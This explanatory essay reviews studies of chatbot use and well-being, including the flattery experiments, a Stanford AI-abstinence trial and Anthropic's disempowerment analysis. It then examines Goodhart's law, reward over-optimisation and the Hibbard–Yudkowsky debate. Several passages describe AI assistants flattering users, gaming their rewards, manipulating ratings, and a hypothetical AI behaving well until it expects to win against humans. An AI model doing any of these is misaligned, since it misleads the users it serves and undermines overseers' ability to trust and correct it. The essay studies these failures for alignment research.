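It is less clear that the flattered participants were worse off. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. For the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, as they explained in an earlier version of the paper. Nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants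 who left the chat unwilling to apologise may not have owed an apology.

The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not well-being. So the case against approval ratings rests mainly on the effects on people outside the conversation and on the imagined quarrels, which at least had an independent verdict. This is enough reason not to treat a high rating as evidence of good advice about a conflict. But we can't draw conclusions from it about ratings of recipes or code, which users can check by trying them.

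### Randomised trials over several weeks

A record that a user took an AI's advice is poor evidence that the advice helped, though it seems a more serious test than whether the user liked it. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that participants said they followed its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. Anderson and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that participants' well-being did not improve.

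People do not follow a chatbot blindly. *Tailored to you* also mentions an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But this protects people only partly, because a language model can also write a persuasive justification for bad advice.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of ChatGPT in 2025. According to the Media Lab, nearly 1,000 people used the chatbot for four weeks, and the researchers varied features such as its personality and whether people spoke or typed. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The results for voice were mixed, so the trial does not clearly show whether a more human-sounding assistant is better for people.

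This design compares versions of a chatbot, but it is less suited to testing whether heavy use is harmful, because users largely choose how long to chat, and those already lonely may chat for longer. Alongside the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, analysed over 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. OpenAI describes this part as a way to correlate users' reported feelings about ChatGPT with features of their conversations. Such correlations help identify heavy emotional use but cannot establish its cause.

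Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that seek a relationship with the user. They varied how strongly the chatbots did this by using steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a trait. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among longitudinal studies that found limited evidence of any change in psychological well-being.

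Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either two weeks or a single day, and a browser extension blocked more than thirty services. Of the participants, 84 per cent said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so companionship was not the main use for most of them.

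Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group (p = 0.03), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. Participants also saw more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported slightly more social support. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The time they spent working had not changed noticeably.

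Their emotional state and broader well-being also did not change significantly during the two weeks or afterwards. An evening mood rating like the one in the running example would probably have missed the effect. Ratings of individual replies would have missed it too, because the replies themselves may have been fine. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. When a chatbot gives someone a good recipe, a rating of the recipe does not reflect the lost phone call to a relative.

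How much this matters depends partly on one's theory of well-being. A hedonist could say the extra company did people little good if they felt no better day to day, while someone with an objective-list theory would count the company itself as a benefit. The study could also easily have missed a small improvement in mood, because Zhao and colleagues planned it to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations.

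The trial has other weaknesses. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel less lonely. Those who gave it up for the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while the other group earned less than $6. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, so those most attached to it may be missing.

Dropout was also uneven. By the end of the two weeks, 26 per cent of the one-day group had left, compared with 14 per cent of the others. If the people who left the one-day group were the more sociable ones, the remaining members would look lonelier and the benefit of stopping would look too large. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for dropout and got similar results. Reweighting can only correct for differences that researchers have measured, but the result is still better evidence of causation than a comparison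 of people who happen to use AI a lot with people who don't.

### How users rated conversations that may have harmed them

The advantage of thumbs-up clicks over these trials is that companies have enormous numbers of them from real use. In its study of disempowerment, Anthropic used them to examine how people rate conversations that may be bad for them. The company counted someone as disempowered if talking to Claude had made their beliefs less accurate, shifted their value judgements away from what they really valued, or led them to act against their own values.

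Anthropic collected about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and excluded the purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for distorted beliefs, values and actions in each remaining conversation, from none to severe, and researchers checked these ratings against human labels. The potential was severe for beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for values in about 1 in 2,100, and for actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The highest rates were in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

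Anthropic rated "potential" because it could see only the conversation. If Claude confirmed without caveat that a user had a rare disease, the company rated the potential as severe, whether or not the user believed it.

Anthropic applied the same analysis to a separate set of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than usual, whether the potential harm concerned beliefs, values or actions. But when there were signs that the user had already acted on what Claude said, the thumbs-up rate was lower than usual for values and actions. These cases include the messages to partners and relatives that users regretted.

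The data don't quite show that people change their minds once they see the consequences, because Anthropic compared different conversations and did not ask anyone to rate the same one twice. People who return to complain about a message that backfired are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who sent one. And users who click either button tend to do so when a conversation was unusually good or bad.

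Even with those reservations, the exception may be the most important result for anyone designing a delayed reward. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept rating their conversations favourably. In a group of about 50 such cases, people had ended relationships, lost money or run into legal trouble, and most still held those beliefs. Asking users later reveals a mistake only if they have recognised it by then. In tampering terms, these users' standards of judgement had changed, so a sincere answer six weeks later would be as misleading as one given on the day.

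Averages are also a poor guide to rare problems. If 1 conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort beliefs, users' ratings of those conversations can't noticeably change a chatbot's overall approval rate.

### Surveys of people who already use AI

Surveys cover a wider range of people and longer periods than the trials do, but respondents have chosen how to use AI. Zhang and colleagues studied people who confide in AI companions (*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also wrote that paper, cite it as an example of a study that cannot separate the effect of AI from existing differences between people. Someone with few friends may confide in a chatbot and also feel low, without the chatbot having caused the low mood.

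Surveying the same people again later helps a little, because it shows what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The survey measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to explain the connection. The result held without the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. But nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and the statistical correction for this relies on assumptions about why they dropped out.

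Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that people's approach to AI tended to be more closely related to their well-being than how much they used Claude. According to Faisal, the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with records of their use. It asked about life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and how capable people felt.

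On Claude.ai, the number of minutes, days and conversations had almost no relationship with any of these, even among the heaviest users. Deliberate use was more strongly related, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for feeling capable and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so deliberate use shares about 13 per cent of its variation with self-knowledge and 3 per cent with life satisfaction.

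Some of that may come from how people answer surveys. The same people reported both how deliberately they used AI and how well they knew themselves, and those who generally think well of their own character will score high on both. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, criticised Anthropic for writing its own questions when validated ones were available, and doubted that the sample was representative. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson noted that Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but said the findings matched his own observations.

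Life satisfaction barely changed over the six months, but people felt slightly less capable, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. A company that measured only satisfaction would have missed this. Among 18- to 24-year-olds the fall was 0.27 points, and a quarter of them said that AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7 per cent of people aged 45 or over. Anthropic found that increased use of Claude did not explain the fall. It suggested that the fall might be partly due to many young people starting a course or a job in September, but there is no way to tell without a comparison group.

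### Where the studies disagree

The studies conflict most clearly on whether using AI is bad for people at all. Zhang and colleagues link AI companionship to lower well-being, and Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30 per cent more likely to have moderate depression. Anthropic found almost no link between amount of use and well-being. These results are all observational, and they concern different people. Counting minutes of use also combines quite different activities, such as talking to an AI character and debugging a spreadsheet.

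The Stanford trial seems to contradict Anthropic's survey more directly, since giving up an ordinary assistant reduced loneliness, but both results could be right. The reduction was only 0.1 standard deviations, which for two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. Most people would describe that as almost no relationship. The survey also asked about relationships in general and did not use a loneliness scale.

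The studies also disagree about long-term users, and this is harder to explain. In the Stanford trial, Zhao and colleagues found that stopping ChatGPT use helped people more if they had had an account for longer, while time spent per day made no difference. In Anthropic's survey, how long people had used Claude had almost no relationship with well-being. The Stanford trial deserves somewhat more weight on the effect of stopping, because the researchers chose at random who would stop. But they did not assign how long people had had an account, and early adopters differ from later ones in many ways. It would take more than one trial to settle the disagreement.

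Results are more consistent for mood and general well-being. The Stanford trial found no significant change in either, and neither Luettgau and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues found evidence of a lasting benefit. Chatbots may have little effect on how people feel over a few weeks. Or broad measures may not be sensitive enough to detect the effects chatbots do have, as the separate result for loneliness suggests.

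### Which signals remain usable

These studies suggest that approval of a reply is a poor training target for personal advice. In a randomised experiment, people preferred the version that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and in real use they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their judgement. Trust and the intention to return followed the same pattern. The studies give no reason to stop using ratings for practical tasks with checkable results.

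Retention and time spent are poor targets for a different reason. They carry very little information about how people are doing, so rewarding an assistant for shorter sessions would bring a developer no closer to well-being than rewarding it for longer ones. How deliberately people use AI looks more informative, but the evidence is a correlation between answers to a company's own questions. An assistant could also probably raise users' scores for deliberate use by telling them how thoughtful they are.

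None of these studies found mood ratings inaccurate about mood, but the ratings did not reflect some changes that many people would care about, such as having more company. They could therefore serve as one measure among several but would make a bad sole reward. The same is true of sentiment at the end of a conversation, and nobody has shown that this sentiment lasts until the evening.

Loneliness scales and reports of time spent with other people responded when researchers changed something real in people's lives. This makes them the most promising signals here, but they are still self-reports, and no one in these studies was training a chatbot to improve them. Cheng and colleagues' count of how often a model endorses the user avoids self-report, but it describes the chatbot's behaviour rather than people's lives.

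Asking users later whether they regret following advice is useful when they can see its results, as with a message to an ex-partner, but much less useful when the advice has changed what they believe. A follow-up survey would need at least some questions whose answers do not depend on the user's opinion of the advice, such as whether they are still in touch with someone they quarrelled with.

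## What optimisation does to an imperfect measure

A loneliness scale that works well in a survey may work badly as a training target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The better-known version, popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

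Neither version explains why the measure fails or whether optimising it becomes useless or harmful. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect the evening mood rating, sometimes at the same time.

### Four ways for a rating to go wrong

The regressional mechanism needs nothing more than random error. In the equation S = W + M + noise, let X stand for the whole error, M and noise together, so that S = W + X. Suppose that W and X vary independently from evening to evening, that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1, and that the average evening rates a 5. Somebody looking for the secret of a good evening picks one that the user rated 8, which is 3 above the mean. The expected W for that evening, measured from its own mean, is

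3 × variance of W / (variance of W + variance of X) = 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5.

So the best estimate of well-being that evening is 6.5, and the remaining 1.5 points are luck or flattery. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula. A very high rating usually requires both a good evening and a favourable error, so choosing high ratings selects for both, in proportion to how much each varies.

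Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) counts it as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because you can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a high score. The discount can also change which behaviour looks best. Suppose one style of conversation has ratings 3 above the mean and an error variance of 1, and another has ratings 2.5 above the mean and an error variance of 0.25. If true well-being has a variance of 1, the first is worth 1.5 after discounting and the second 2.0. But if the error variance is the same for every style, a higher rating always means higher expected well-being, so random error alone gives no reason to stop optimising.

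Extremal failures are worse because the relationship between the measure and well-being changes. A developer might train a reward model on ordinary evenings, when the assistant sent between zero and three encouraging messages. Within that range, more encouragement may go with better evenings, so the reward model learns to score it highly. Training then pushes the assistant towards forty messages a day, where the developer has no data. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where a relationship that holds within the observed range differs outside it, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for. Similarly, once a user rates most evenings 10 on the mood slider, a better evening can't raise the rating.

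In the causal mechanism, acting on the system breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The compliment at five to nine raises the rating by lifting the user's mood just as they give it, and moving the slider's starting position changes the rating without even changing the mood. Sleep is a milder case, because it improves both well-being and the rating. An assistant that gets all its users to sleep well has done them good, but how they feel in the evening now varies mainly for other reasons, so the rating may be a poorer guide to what to do next.

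The adversarial mechanism involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the possibly apocryphal story that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A product team with a bonus tied to the evening rating could stop asking for ratings on Mondays. Users could learn that a low rating makes the assistant more attentive the next day. The assistant is also rewarded on the measure and could game it, much as the cobra breeders did. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for deliberate manipulation, but researchers have since caught more capable models gaming their rewards.

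### Rare, enormous errors

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a very high score still indicates a good deal of well-being. That changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

If W and X are both normal with variance 1, the most likely explanation for a score 10 points above the mean is that each contributed 5 (ignoring for now that the slider stops at 10). This is about 70 billion times as likely as X contributing all 10. If instead the probability of a large error falls only with the fourth power of its size, so that doubling an error makes it 16 times less likely, X contributing all 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. The expected W is then about 0.4 instead of 5, and for a score 100 points above the mean it is about 0.04. At scores this high, selecting harder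 lowers the expected well-being towards that of an evening picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for independent errors whose tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value. They also proved a result about a common safeguard in training. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from the one they started with, and they measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

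KL = sum over all replies of P(reply) × log [P(reply) / Q(reply)],

where P is the trained model's probability of giving a reply and Q is the starting model's. Training then maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model which stays close to its starting point will also stay where the reward is fairly accurate.

With heavy-tailed errors, this hope can fail. For example, one reply in a billion from the starting model might score at least 1,000 points too high. A trained model that gives such replies one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 1 point, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.013. If the errors are a million points instead, the model needs to give the overrated replies only one time in a million to gain the same point, and under the same fourth-power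 law the divergence is about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors have heavy tails, some model always exists with as high a reward and as little drift as you like. Such a model's users are on average no better off, because almost every conversation is the same as before.

A small KL divergence therefore doesn't show that training has been harmless, because it measures the average change in a model's behaviour, which one absurd reply in a thousand hardly affects. However, Kwa and colleagues did not show that training will produce such a model, and they think reward and KL divergence are more likely to rise together. The KL penalty works much better when the measure's errors have light tails. If those errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

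To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, then searched for texts that one of the models would greatly overrate. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. If a model gave the most overrated text from this search in 1 per cent of its responses, its average reward would rise by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about two fairly small reward models, but the researchers could not search every possible text, and scores for emotional conversations may behave differently.

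Capping the reward rules out enormous errors. The evening slider already has a cap, but a reward model that predicts the slider usually doesn't, so the developer would have to add one. Kwa and colleagues warn that caps can distort the goal when the true stakes vary enormously. A stock-trading program with a capped reward, for example, would disregard very large gains and losses. Similarly, an assistant that persuades someone with chest pains to call an ambulance does far more good than a 10 can record, but under a cap it would earn the same reward as it would for a very pleasant evening.

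### What the measure leaves out

The models so far represent well-being as one number plus an error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, instead divide what people care about into several attributes and reward the AI system for only some of them. In their example of a content recommendation platform, the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The last is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they reward.

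The model assumes that people always want more of each attribute, that each attribute uses up limited resources such as time or attention, and that each has a minimum below which it can't fall. It also assumes that the system can trade any attribute for any other and does so until the reward is as high as possible. If this process converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and increase the reward, so it would not have finished optimising.

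Losing the attributes the reward leaves out need not be a disaster, since gains elsewhere might make up for it. A further theorem shows that they can't under a condition called compactness, which is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either out of reach or bad. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete reward eventually brings people's well-being down to any given level, however low, provided the minimum of some missing attribute is low enough.

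The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, accepts the result about minimums but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. Neth's example has two good things, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Total value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness (x) and beauty (y), for a total of 6.64. A system rewarded only for happiness ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, even though compactness holds and the reward ignores beauty.

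Compactness is too weak in this respect because its guarantee depends on minimums that may not be low enough to matter. If beauty could fall to −5, the same system would raise happiness only to 4.32, leaving a total of about −0.7. Compactness is also too strong, since it excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level. The running example puts W on a scale from 0 to 10, so the theorem about unlimited harm doesn't apply to it, although an assistant could obviously still make its user's life worse.

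Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "minimal balance", the best achievable state always contains more than the minimum of at least one thing the reward leaves out. Full optimisation of the reward then misses the best state, though it may still improve on the present. "Actual balance" is stronger and requires that some missing feature is above its minimum now, and that any achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than they were before. For example, if an assistant is rewarded only for the mood of a user who has a few close friends, actual balance holds if no gain in mood could make up for losing all human company.

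This is a more convincing account of the danger, partly because it needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, which can have gaps, rather than an exact scale of value. But the conclusion is about the end of optimisation and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that the system can push the missing feature to its minimum. An assistant has limited control over its user's friendships, and training may encourage seeing friends if that is one of the best ways to improve the evening rating. The danger is greatest for things that compete with the rating, or that affect it too slowly to influence training.

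Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the missing attributes constant, so that a higher reward means more value, and regularly changing the reward to suit the current state of the world. When both remedies are used, their model reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires developers to know which attributes matter most at each moment and to hold steady things they may be unable to measure, and developers who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

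Neth's modest suggestion, "chill optimization", is to stop optimising a proxy when things start getting worse and look for a better one. People can sometimes tell that their lives are getting worse without being able to measure it. But if the harm takes months to appear, or something unrelated happens in the meantime, they may stop too late or blame the wrong cause.

### Wrong weights in a well-being index

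Adding the missing attributes to the reward solves only part of the problem. Economists who want governments to measure national well-being face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2020) support collecting such measures regularly. But they warn that answers to a single question do not seem to capture everything people care about, and that the measures are not yet ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. Combining several questions into an index could capture more, but the weights can also do harm.

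Suppose an index combines happiness and security, and gives happiness three times the weight of security even though people value the two equally. While the government only watches the index, the mismatch in weights does little harm. If a good year raises both happiness and security from 5 to 6, the index rises from 20 to 24 and the true total from 10 to 12, both increases of 20 per cent.

Now suppose the government makes the index its target, with resources that limit happiness² + security² to 100. It starts with 7 of each, for an index of 28 and a true total of 14. The highest possible index is about 31.6, which the government reaches with about 9.5 of happiness and 3.2 of security. The index has then risen by 13 per cent, while the true total has fallen by 10 per cent, to about 12.6. The true total fell even though the index left nothing out and nobody cheated. The weights had been harmless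 because happiness and security rose together, but a government pursuing the index has a reason to trade security for happiness.

An index that accurately describes how people's lives have been changing may still have weights that are badly wrong for deciding how to change them. A developer who combined the five pillars of the PERMA-Profiler into one reward would run this risk.

### Over-optimisation in language models

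In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's performance changes as it is trained harder on an imperfect reward. Asking people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with the gold model's preferences and trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the replies with the gold model.

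The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. The researchers saw this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, the method of the companion-chat trials, where n is the number of drafts. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores closely followed

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

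where α describes the early gains and β the later losses. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, the model loses all its gains by the time it has drifted four times as far, in KL terms, as it had at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted what would happen with up to 60,000.

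Larger reward models and more training data improved the results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the replies for a given amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

Random error alone can't explain a curve that turns downwards. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which the language model produces replies unlike any the reward model had learned from. Kwa and colleagues add that if the reward models in these experiments were as light-tailed as the ones they tested, the errors must depend on quality in some way.

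The experiments covered only the gap between a reward model and its judge. For the evening assistant, that is the gap between a predicted rating and the rating a user would give. Collecting fresh ratings during training would help close this gap, but would not narrow the gap between the rating and the user's well-being. Gao and colleagues named this second gap, between what judges choose and what people really want, as the main limitation of their work.

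### Stopping early

If performance rises before it falls, a developer could try to stop training near the peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a rule for doing so. They first measured how common the fall is by training programs in small simulated worlds, such as grids to cross, on rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. Performance on the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

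"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" gives a geometric explanation of how optimising a proxy can eventually lower the true reward. Each possible policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function to a direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, moving along the proxy at first improves both. Eventually training reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. The direction that now raises the proxy fastest may lead away from the true reward. The same can happen at each new face, where the direction changes again.

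To use the stopping rule, a developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the rate falls below half its maximum. In the experiments, this rule prevented the fall in true reward every time. But it also sacrificed between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might begin to fall.

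Losing that much might be acceptable for an assistant that could otherwise harm people, but the developer would have to know the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. However, no expert can measure W directly. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the rule may give no protection.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and strong optimisation plausibly ends in harm by default. They are right that a developer can't simply aim for the peak, but it is less certain that harm is the default. Four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no fall, though these used tiny worlds with artificial rewards, so they are weak evidence about chatbots.

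### Harmless and harmful failures

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which the measure loses its connection with the goal and further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which further optimisation harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form and drops the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the goal. It considers only cases where the measure exceeds a threshold, and then keeps raising that threshold.

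| Case | Does the measure still track the goal among the highest scores? | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Yes | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Less and less | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not required either way | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not required either way | Approaches its minimum |

The worked example at the start of this section is benign. Among evenings with extremely high ratings, the exact rating says almost nothing about which was best, but those evenings are still much better than average. When the goal and the error are both normal but may be related, the expected goal for a high score is approximately

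score × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them, all measured from their means. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives one half, as before.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption, a higher rating can imply lower well-being. Suppose that well-being has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5 because the assistant tends to flatter more when it helps less. Expected well-being then falls by 0.25 points for each extra point of rating, so a rating 2 points above the mean implies well-being half a point below it. This can happen even with light tails. Kwa and colleagues warn of another case, in which the rating is correct on average at every level of well-being, but large errors occur only on ordinary days. Almost all extreme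 ratings then come from ordinary days, and expected well-being never gets more than 1 point above the mean, however high the rating.

For the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi combine a heavy-tailed error with a goal that tends to be low when the error is high. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards its minimum of zero. Making the error's tail somewhat lighter speeds up the fall, the opposite of what happens when goal and error are independent. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter in one version, and to an eighth in a version with a lighter tail. So to know whether optimisation is safe, a developer has to check whether the errors are largest when people are doing badly, as well as how extreme the errors are.

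### When optimising a proxy still helps

In the simplest favourable case, the measure and the goal are jointly normally distributed and positively correlated. Selecting higher scores then always raises the expected value of the goal, though it may raise the score much more. But the correlation has to hold across the actions the AI system might take, and it could be negative across those even if it is strongly positive across people's ordinary days.

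Outside the normal case, extreme errors also have to be rare or impossible, which a cap on the reward can ensure. The reward has to give sensible weight to anything the system could sacrifice for a higher score, unless something else protects it. For the evening assistant, a minimum amount of time with friends would protect that time without an exact weight, though somebody would still have to measure it.

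Where the developer can't establish any of this, weak optimisation is safer than strong. Choosing the best of four drafts makes any particular reply at most four times as likely as it was before. If the starting model gives a harmful reply once in a million times, the chosen reply will be that one at most four times in a million, however badly the reward model overrates it. A limit on average drift doesn't give this protection, as the heavy-tailed case showed. But excellent replies are subject to the same fourfold limit, so the assistant can't become much better than its starting model either.

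## Would a machine rewarded by smiles pursue happiness?

The results on Goodhart's law mostly assume that an AI system pursues its reward. An older dispute concerns what a system trained on signs of happiness would pursue. It began with *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard proposed that fairly simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into much more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that people's happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. He preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them as a lawyer might.

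Hibbard's proposal was more careful than its critics sometimes suggest. He wanted machines to value predicted future happiness, and perhaps health and wealth, as well as immediate smiles. He also warned against maximising average happiness. If five people rate their lives at 9, 8, 7, 3 and 3, the average is 6, and it rises to 8 if the two unhappy people die. He wanted machines to act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

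### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the proposal would be fatal. In a book chapter he drafted in 2006, he asked whether a superintelligent AI with these values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. His argument has four premises:

1. Labelled examples do not determine which category a system learns from them.
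2. A powerful optimiser will reach cases far outside its examples.
3. Some of those cases, such as images, drugged people or mannequins, will satisfy the reward more cheaply than happy people do.
4. A system too weak to produce such cases has to please people in ordinary ways, so its good behaviour is no evidence about what it will do later.

Labelled examples usually fit more than one category. A black-and-white picture of two by two pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels ten of the pictures, 64 ways of sorting all 16 still fit every label. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the same calculation for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, where there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and vastly more ways to sort them. Learning still works because every learning method favours some categories over others, but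 the ones it favours may not match what the person labelling the pictures had in mind.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that may not be true. US Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a better-documented case, a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The tank story also illustrates a risk for audits, because data kept out of training can share the training data's flaws, as the second 100 photographs did.

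The premise about distant cases is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, with a far more powerful optimiser. In an email exchange with Hibbard in June 2006, Yudkowsky explained why good early behaviour would not help. While the AI is young, he wrote, it can't fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can, an enormous number of tiny smiles outweighs its programmers' frowns. In an earlier exchange, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in his reply, Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that expected to lose a fight with humans would behave well until it expected to win.

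### Hibbard's replies

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of making contradictory assumptions. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario is intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet it can't tell a smiley face from a human one, which even simple neural networks can learn to do. Hibbard argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser that reads people better than people do.

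Hibbard also thought the tank story was irrelevant. He saw reinforcement learning as the problem of learning from reward, which many different algorithms can solve. His examples included natural selection and science, where successful predictions reinforce theories. So the failure of one weak classifier is weak evidence about whatever algorithm eventually produces a superintelligence.

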